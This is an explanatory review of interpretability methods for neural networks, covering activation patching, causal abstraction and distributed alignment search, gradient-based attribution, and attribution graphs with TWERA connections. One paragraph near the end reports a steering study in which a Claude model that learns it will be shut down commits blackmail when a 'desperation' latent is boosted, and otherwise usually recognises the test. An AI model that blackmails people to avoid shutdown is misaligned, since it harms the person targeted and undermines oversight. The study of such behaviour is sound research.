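| AND: 3 if both are 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: 3 if either is 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
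| Sum: 1.5A + 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When an output needs both features A and B (the AND case), restoring A alone does nothing because B is still missing, so only corrupting finds the two features. When either feature is enough (the OR case), corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still there, so only restoring finds them. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss both features.

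Restoring a component's activation tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. In the AND case each feature is necessary but not sufficient, while in the OR case each is sufficient but not necessary. "Sufficient" here means sufficient in combination with everything the two prompts have in common, since the corrupted run still supplies that.

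Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Restoring just one of these to its clean value recovers the behaviour only if it is the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the clean words and the head's clean output. A successful restoration may therefore identify a late step but not the steps that led to it.

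In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two directions to classify connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only corrupting found it, OR if only restoring found it, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this was nearly guaranteed because they had labelled connections OR only when corrupting failed to find them.

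The labels also depend on how many connections the researcher keeps from each direction. If the researcher keeps many more from corrupting than from restoring, some additive connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers and found the agreement acceptable. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also recommends combining the two directions.

### Who gets the milk

The best-known circuit found with these methods is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John going to the store. After "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated and predicts the other.

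*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises the later part of the circuit. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. This signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and it turns attention away from that position. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. On average, the correct name's logit is about 3.5 higher than the repeated name's, which means the model favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1.

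Different second prompts pick out different parts of this process. The first row shows the original prompt.

| Prompt | Right answer | Its position | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary | First | |
| Alice and John … John gave | Alice | First | The name |
| John and Mary … John gave | Mary | Second | The position |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Second | Both |

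The third prompt is especially useful. Its answer is "Mary", the same as for the original. But if we copy only its position signal into the original run, the name movers should attend to the second name, and the model should answer "John". A successful swap therefore produces an answer that neither run gave. (The score from 0 to 1 no longer works, because the two runs have nearly the same logit difference and the denominator is close to zero.)

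Besides the backup heads, Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently lower the right answer's score, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging whether a circuit is complete. Chen and colleagues later labeled connections as AND or OR and compared these labels with the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the components. OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are interchangeable, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

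### Matching a network to an algorithm

A large patching effect shows that a component matters on the chosen prompts, but not what it represents. Researchers can test what it represents with causal abstraction, which compares the network with an explicit algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network, then check whether swapping the variable's value between two inputs has the same effect on the output as swapping the activations of the matching part.

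*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is 1 if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), then whether the second pair does ($B_2$), and then compares the two results.

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
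| Input X: first pair matches, second differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input Y: first pair differs, second matches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input X with $B_1$ taken from Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To test the match, we run the network on Y, copy the activations of the part that supposedly holds $B_1$ into a run on X, and see whether the answer becomes 1. This is called an interchange intervention, and it uses the same operation as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result. Because X and Y both have the answer 0, a part that only carried Y's final answer would fail the test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

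In a network built by hand, $B_1$ could be a pair of neurons computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$. In trained networks, neurons rarely correspond so neatly to an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which no set of neurons in a trained network corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$, but the network did match the algorithm after the layer's activations were rotated.

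### Learning what to swap

A rotation matters because swapping whole neurons also swaps every other feature that uses them. In the two-neuron layer, chess was the pattern (1, 1) and tax law was (1, −1). Suppose we want to add chess to a text about neither topic, whose activation is (0, 0). Copying only the first neuron from a chess text gives (1, 0), which is half chess and half tax law. Copying the component along the chess direction gives (1, 1) and leaves tax law at zero.

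For a direction $v$ of length 1, copying the reading from a source activation $h_s$ into a base activation $h_b$ gives

$$h_b' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions to swap. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. DAS uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activations so that, after a swap, the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on held-out examples.

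*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used DAS to look for the name-position signal in GPT-2. At the last token, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave about 70% accuracy. That layer's attention block seemed to supply most of the signal, since accuracy was about 11% just before the layer and 48% in the attention block's output.

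Wang and colleagues had attributed this job to two heads in layer 8. Wu and colleagues found that leaving either head out of the swap lowered interchange accuracy the most, but that neither worked alone and the two together reached less than 20%. They concluded that the signal is spread over all the heads in the layer. The experiment shows that swapping only these two heads usually fails to change the answer, but it doesn't establish that every head carries the signal. Interchange accuracy counts only complete changes of answer, so a head that supplied a third of the signal could score 0% alone.

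### A swap that opens a dormant route

Since DAS searches for any direction that produces the right output, it may find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It can happen with only two dimensions. Suppose the activation is (−1, 0) on the base prompt and (1, 0) on the source prompt, and later layers use only the second dimension, which is zero on both prompts.

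Swapping either dimension alone does nothing. Along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, however, the readings are about −0.71 and 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times $v$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The new activation is at right angles to both of the real ones. The prompts differ along the first dimension, but the effect on the output comes from the second, which is normally dormant. The steering vector for positive reviews has the same problem, except that here the size of the push comes from real activations.

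MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block turns 3,072 neuron activations into an update with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on later computation. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that lay in these disconnected dimensions and repeated the swap along what remained.

They used prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the correct name loses its entire lead, and a larger reduction means the wrong name takes the lead.

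| What they swapped at the last token | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

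The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The result in the first row is at least as important, because swapping the whole MLP layer should have transferred the position signal if the layer carried it. Instead, the swap slightly increased the correct name's lead.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that real activations naturally vary in disconnected dimensions, so a perfectly good direction may have a disconnected part too. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, which has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

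$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. Swapping its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5, although the first unit is disconnected and the second is always zero on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit the real carrier and the diagonal an illusion. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this gave an output of only 1.8, so the third unit's direction appeared to fail the test.

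That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the whole line, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and looks better than the third unit. So neither version of the test can identify the illusion in the toy network. The GPT-2 result is less vulnerable to this objection because the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

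Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the lead can fall by half without changing the behaviour, for example when a probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. This argument seems right here, because 46.7% of an average lead of 3.5 logits is about 1.6 logits, which is a substantial effect for one direction.

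Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce the source prompt's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

The two papers agree more about GPT-2's name-position signal than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found an accuracy of only about 4% in the layer 8 MLP, and concluded that it carries almost no information about position. When explaining an ordinary output, the label matters less than whether the model was using the route before the swap.

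### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS normally allows only rotations, and that restriction has no basis in the definition of causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The assumptions are that:

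- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- some activation in every layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can recode that activation as a value of $B_1$ plus everything else about the input. A swap then creates a new combination, such as X with Y's value of $B_1$. If no real input has that code, the map can translate it back into any activation that produces the required answer. The network then only turns that activation into an output, because the map has already computed the algorithm's answer.

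Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the sentences about Mary and John in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The map also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that had never learned the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

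So we learn almost nothing about the network from a high score with a flexible map. The theorem doesn't apply if maps are restricted to rotations, but that restriction assumes an answer to an open question about how networks represent features. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. A rotation cannot separate the symbol from its position, because both are stored along the same line.

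Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system implements any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. They think the match still gives real control over the network, and that having such a match is a reasonable minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. But a match can be real without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody used to find the match, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

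Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their nonlinear map generalised to new sentences in the main experiments but failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so its success depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Running the same search on a network with random weights is another useful check, because a method that succeeds there can't be relying on anything the network learned.

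Even generalisation would not give each variable a unique location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match carries over to any reversible recoding of the network. A researcher who says that $B_1$ is in a particular subspace is therefore also claiming that certain coordinates are natural for that network.

### Three kinds of causal claim

The disputes over DAS are partly about how much we can conclude from a successful swap. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

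| Claim | Rung | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This description predicts when the latent fires | Association | Predictions on new text |
| Position can be read from this layer | Association | A probe tested on new sentences |
| Swapping this direction tends to change the answer on sentences like these | Intervention | Average effect over many pairs |
| On this sentence, the model would have answered "John" if the direction had had its other value | Counterfactual | The same sentence with that one edit, and a statement of what stays fixed |

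The claim "this is the mechanism" does not fit into any one row because it implies both that the component is necessary and that no other component would do. A patch that restores the behaviour shows only that the component is sufficient on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions as a practical step towards closing this gap, though ruling out alternatives takes separate work.

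In a pilot study, they also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The result depends on how the annotators interpreted those verbs, so it doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit to a single run. We can rerun a network on the same sentence with one number changed, whereas we can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug. It is harder to decide which edit corresponds to "the model didn't represent the position", and whether later heads should be free to respond to it. If they are, we measure the component's effect after any self-repair. To measure its contribution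 without self-repair, we hold the later heads at their original values.

Even a correct counterfactual can miss a cause, since in the OR case neither feature makes a difference by itself.

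## Estimating effects from gradients and connections

Rerunning a network with one number changed is easy, but a large dictionary has too many latents to test them all this way. Suppose 300 latents are active on each token in each of 30 layers. A 100-token prompt then has 900,000 active latents, and removing them one at a time would take twelve and a half hours at 20 runs a second. A hundred such prompts would take about seven weeks, because the computation grows with the number of prompts times the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore estimate most effects and intervene only on a short list of latents.

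### Attribution patching

The cheapest estimate treats the network as a straight line. Let $M(a)$ be an output measure, such as a logit, as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that a patch would make. If $\delta$ is small, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ measures how steeply $M$ changes with each number in $a$. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, therefore needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. Ablating latent $i$ subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation, so the estimated effect on $M$ is $-z_i\,(\nabla M\cdot d_i)$.

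This fails when further increases in $a$ no longer change the output. Suppose a logit rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat, so $M(a)=\min(a,1)$.

| Change in $a$ | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 |
| From 4 to 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the component supplies the whole logit, but its estimated effect is zero because a small change at 4 doesn't change the logit.

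Errors in real models can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of connections between components with the effects measured by exact patching, and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. By the best-fitting line, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. The curve for the connection with the largest estimate flattened out, as in the second row.

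Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, wrote the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $M$ curves. Most of this curvature comes from later layers, and it had almost no correlation with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. A researcher therefore can't tell whether to trust an estimate by looking at the component alone.

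For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of attribution patching, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7% on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. The error on factual recall was above 40% in all five models tested. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out.

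### Gradients at more than one point

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average along the path from the old activation to the new one:

$$\delta\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path from 4 to 0 and 1 for the last quarter. The average gradient is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives the correct effect, −1. For a single component on its own path, the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows.

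However, every component needs its own path, so with ten steps the method takes more computation than the exact patch it is supposed to replace, which takes one forward run. Zhang and Wang put the GPU time at about 25 days per task for models with 8 billion parameters. Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate and cuts the time to between 2.4 and 28.7 hours, but it still takes two backward passes per component. More steps don't always reduce the error. On the sentences about Mary and John, integrated gradients had an error of about 17% in Pythia-410M with 10 steps and 18% with 35, so much of that error probably has another source.

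Moving all the components along their paths together takes much less computation, but it estimates each component's share of their joint effect rather than the effect of removing it alone. Suppose the logit is $3\min(A+B,\,1)$ and features A and B are both 1. Removing A alone doesn't change the logit. If A and B go to zero together, each has an average gradient of 1.5, so each gets an estimated effect of −1.5. This is a sensible way to divide the effect of removing both, but it is a wrong prediction of the effect of removing only A.

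Another approach uses a few exact patches to correct the rest of the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. A component's error also tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts would not remove it. They measured exact effects on some prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and added it to the average estimates for new prompts. This reduced the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. A single prompt provides less data for a correction. In that setting, a similar method for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B produced 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

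### What relevance propagation holds constant

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass for all the components, but it changes how credit flows through some operations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied it to patching. For example, the Swish function in a gated neuron multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z=-1.28$ the function reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, and its gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates that changing $z$ has no effect. RelP treats the factor, about 0.22 here, as a constant. For a change in $z$ from −1.28 to 0, it estimates an increase of 0.28, which is exact. For a change from −1.28 to 2, it estimates 0.71, but the true increase is 2.04.

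RelP also halves the credit that passes through a product. If the two factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6, for a total of 12, although the product is 6. Halving gives each factor a credit of 3, so the total equals the product.

On 100 prompt pairs like the one about Mary and John, RelP's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better in the seven other models tested, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large, so these results support using RelP to rank components more than to measure their effects.

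RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it misses effects that come from changes in attention. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position signal works by changing where the name mover heads attend, and RelP can't credit the signal for that effect.

Relevance propagation is also used to read activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include it in an improved version of the J-lens that more reliably detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

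### SHAP scores against interventions

SHAP is a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among features, using Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the logit is 3 when A, B or both are present and 0 otherwise, whichever is added first contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 1.5.

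Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores identify the latents that affect a model. They used a dictionary of 32,768 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained two probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 common latents. They scored each latent's contribution to the probe's prediction, then steered the 116 latents one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the difference between two logits ("wonderful" minus "awful").

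For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and they did not detectably predict the direction of those effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods identify causes.

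That conclusion seems right, but the experiment is weak evidence against gradient methods in general, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions test GPT-2. Approximation errors can't explain the mismatch. For the linear probe, all three methods give the same answer, with no approximation, yet they matched the interventions no better (0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction). Part of the explanation may be that the probe relies on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use.

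The poor result for direction probably has a simpler cause, sampling noise. A latent's average score under the linear probe is its probe weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly noise. A latent with a weight of +2 and means of 0.28 and 0.30 would score −0.04, which has the wrong sign. The probe weights, which don't involve this subtraction, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

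Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did. In another test, the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. SHAP ranked a latent whose activation had changed above a random one 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time after a deletion (chance is 50%). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion slightly changes many latents. Another possible reason is that a latent that is no longer active has an activation of zero. This is close to the average for most latents, so any score based on the difference from the average will be small.

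Attribution patching avoids the mismatch between probe and model by taking gradients of the language model's own output.

### From scores to circuits

A ranking of latents doesn't show how they work together. Marks and colleagues (2025) connected latents from several sparse autoencoders into what they call sparse feature circuits. Each node is either a latent or the part of an activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They estimate each node's effect, using integrated gradients for greater accuracy, and keep the nodes above a threshold. An edge from latent $u$ to a later latent $v$ estimates how much of $u$'s effect on the output passes through $v$:

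$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_v}\;\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial z_u}\;\Delta z_u$$

Suppose a patch lowers $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $v$, and each unit of $v$ adds 3 to the logit. The edge is then −3. Researchers can test the circuit for faithfulness the same way they test a circuit of neurons. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that relevance propagation gave circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

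Several MLP blocks may lie between $u$ and $v$, and the edge replaces all of them with a gradient. This approximation can fail for the same reasons as before.

### Attribution graphs

Transcoders get around the MLP blocks by replacing them. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Replacing the MLP blocks with this transcoder gives a replacement model, which has latents instead of MLP neurons.

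Attention and normalisation still make the paths between latents nonlinear. Researchers therefore run the model on one prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. The input to each latent is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for this work, takes the formula for a connection from Ameisen and colleagues (2025). Multiplied by the strength of the source latent, it gives the edge from $s$ to $t$:

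$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,(w_t\cdot J\,d_s)$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $w_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ maps a change at the source's layer and token position to the resulting change at the target's, with attention and normalisation held fixed. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the nodes are the prompt tokens, the latents active at each layer and position, and the candidate output tokens. Researchers then delete edges too weak to matter.

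The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input, but a source's contribution to that input can differ from its effect on how strongly the latent fires. Suppose a latent receives 2, 1 and 0.5 from three sources and fires with a strength equal to its total input, but only if that input exceeds 2. Removing the source that supplies 1 lowers its strength from 3.5 to 2.5. Removing the source that supplies 2 leaves an input of only 1.5, so the latent stops firing and its strength falls by 3.5. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph, like RelP, also leaves out any latent's influence on where the model attends.

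The best-known graph comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and those to the answer "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats such a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only after an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues intervened by replacing the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents, and the model answered "Sacramento".

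Interventions are necessary because a graph describes the replacement model. A replacement that is only required to match the original's outputs could compute them differently. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a more systematic check on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each of 86 latents, the researchers used the graph to predict how strongly earlier latents influenced it. They then removed the earlier latents one at a time in the original model and measured the changes. Predictions and measurements matched about as well as in earlier work on cross-layer transcoders for a language model. The 86 latents came from the paper's case studies, so they may not be typical.

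### Two latents for "green"

People usually label the nodes of a graph by the text that activates them and the tokens they promote. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show how these labels can mislead. When they asked a Claude model "What is the color of grass?", two cross-layer transcoder latents for "green", A and B, were active on the same token in nearby middle layers. Both fired mostly on computer code involving the color green, and the tokens they promoted most strongly were all related to green. Inhibiting latent B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting latent A left it unchanged.

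The difference lay in the later latents that each one connected to. To find these, one can start with virtual weights. The virtual weight $V_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly one latent reads what another writes, regardless of the prompt. But a latent may have large virtual weights to others that never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

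$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{s\to t}$$

The fraction is the source's average strength over ordinary text, weighted toward tokens where the target fires strongly. Suppose a latent has a virtual weight of 2 to a target that never fires alongside it, and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a second target. If its weighted average strength for the second target is 6, its TWERA scores are 0 and 3, which reverses the order of the two connections.

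Latent A's top connections by TWERA led to latents that predict the digits of hexadecimal color codes or recognize the code that sets such colors. Latent B's led to latents for naming colors in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". These connections suggested that A should matter for a prompt about hex codes, so the researchers asked for the hex value of green. When they inhibited A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is good evidence for their reading of A, because they chose the prompt based on A's connections. It doesn't rule out that A contributed slightly to the answer about grass, because the researchers report only whether that answer changed.

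They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the model's behaviour on a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely each was to have this effect, and scored each ranking from 0 if the correct latent came first to 1 if it came last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average normalized rank |
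|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating examples alone were barely better than guessing. The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but not by much. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.4 for examples alone and 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Inhibiting each candidate would be quicker when there are only a few, so TWERA is more useful for narrowing down a longer list.

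Goel and colleagues applied the same method to several latents related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. One latent's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others' suggested only discussing it. Of these latents, only the first made the model commit blackmail when steered upwards. As in other steering experiments, this does not show that the latent would cause blackmail without steering.

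Because TWERA relies on averages over ordinary text, it can miss connections that matter only in rare circumstances.

### Connections that come from overlap

Many large virtual weights have no useful function and exist only because feature directions overlap. When three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, reading along one picks up −0.5 of each of the others. A network meant to copy each feature to its own output will therefore also have a weight of −0.5 between every pair of different features. Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's performance.

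Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained it again from different starting weights. The useful weights were large in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. But in a more complicated network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

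Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a language model simple enough to write out almost in full. The model had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder with 4,096 latents for the MLP block and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and logits. This gave 331 million weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

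In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Of the model's three paths to the output, the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP block to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

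The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on average. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of one token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p$ is the probability of the token. If $s$ is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 20,000 times as much. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

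The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It was also harmful, because it could only promote a wrong answer. Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Large weights were sometimes very helpful. For example, a latent for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. Large weights were misleading for a different reason in a latent that fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, as if it detected where a token is in the text, but the position signals that arrived directly and those that arrived through attention nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant input. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens mattered more, since they kept the latent from firing on those tokens.

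Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which makes the right token about 1% less likely on average. But the remaining 30% is about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average, so a better way to pick out interference would still leave tens of millions to interpret. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range. Turner and colleagues think that replacing these tokens and latents with better units is more likely to give a readable model than finding a better way to filter the weights.

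Attribution graphs partly avoid the problem, and Olah and colleagues give this as the main reason for developing them. A latent that is inactive on a prompt contributes nothing, so most interference weights do not appear in that prompt's graph. Interference between two active latents still appears, and it may have helped cause the model's output. Some researchers suspect that interference weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Ignoring these weights may therefore make it easier to see what a model learned but harder to predict what it will do on an unusual input.

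### How far circuit tracing has got

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends circuit tracing beyond language models to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both text and images, and *DifFRACT* extends it to image generation. Circuit tracing still takes a lot of labour. In the vision-language study, each graph covered a single prompt, and human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that explanations confirmed by intervention are valid in principle but argues that producing them doesn't scale.

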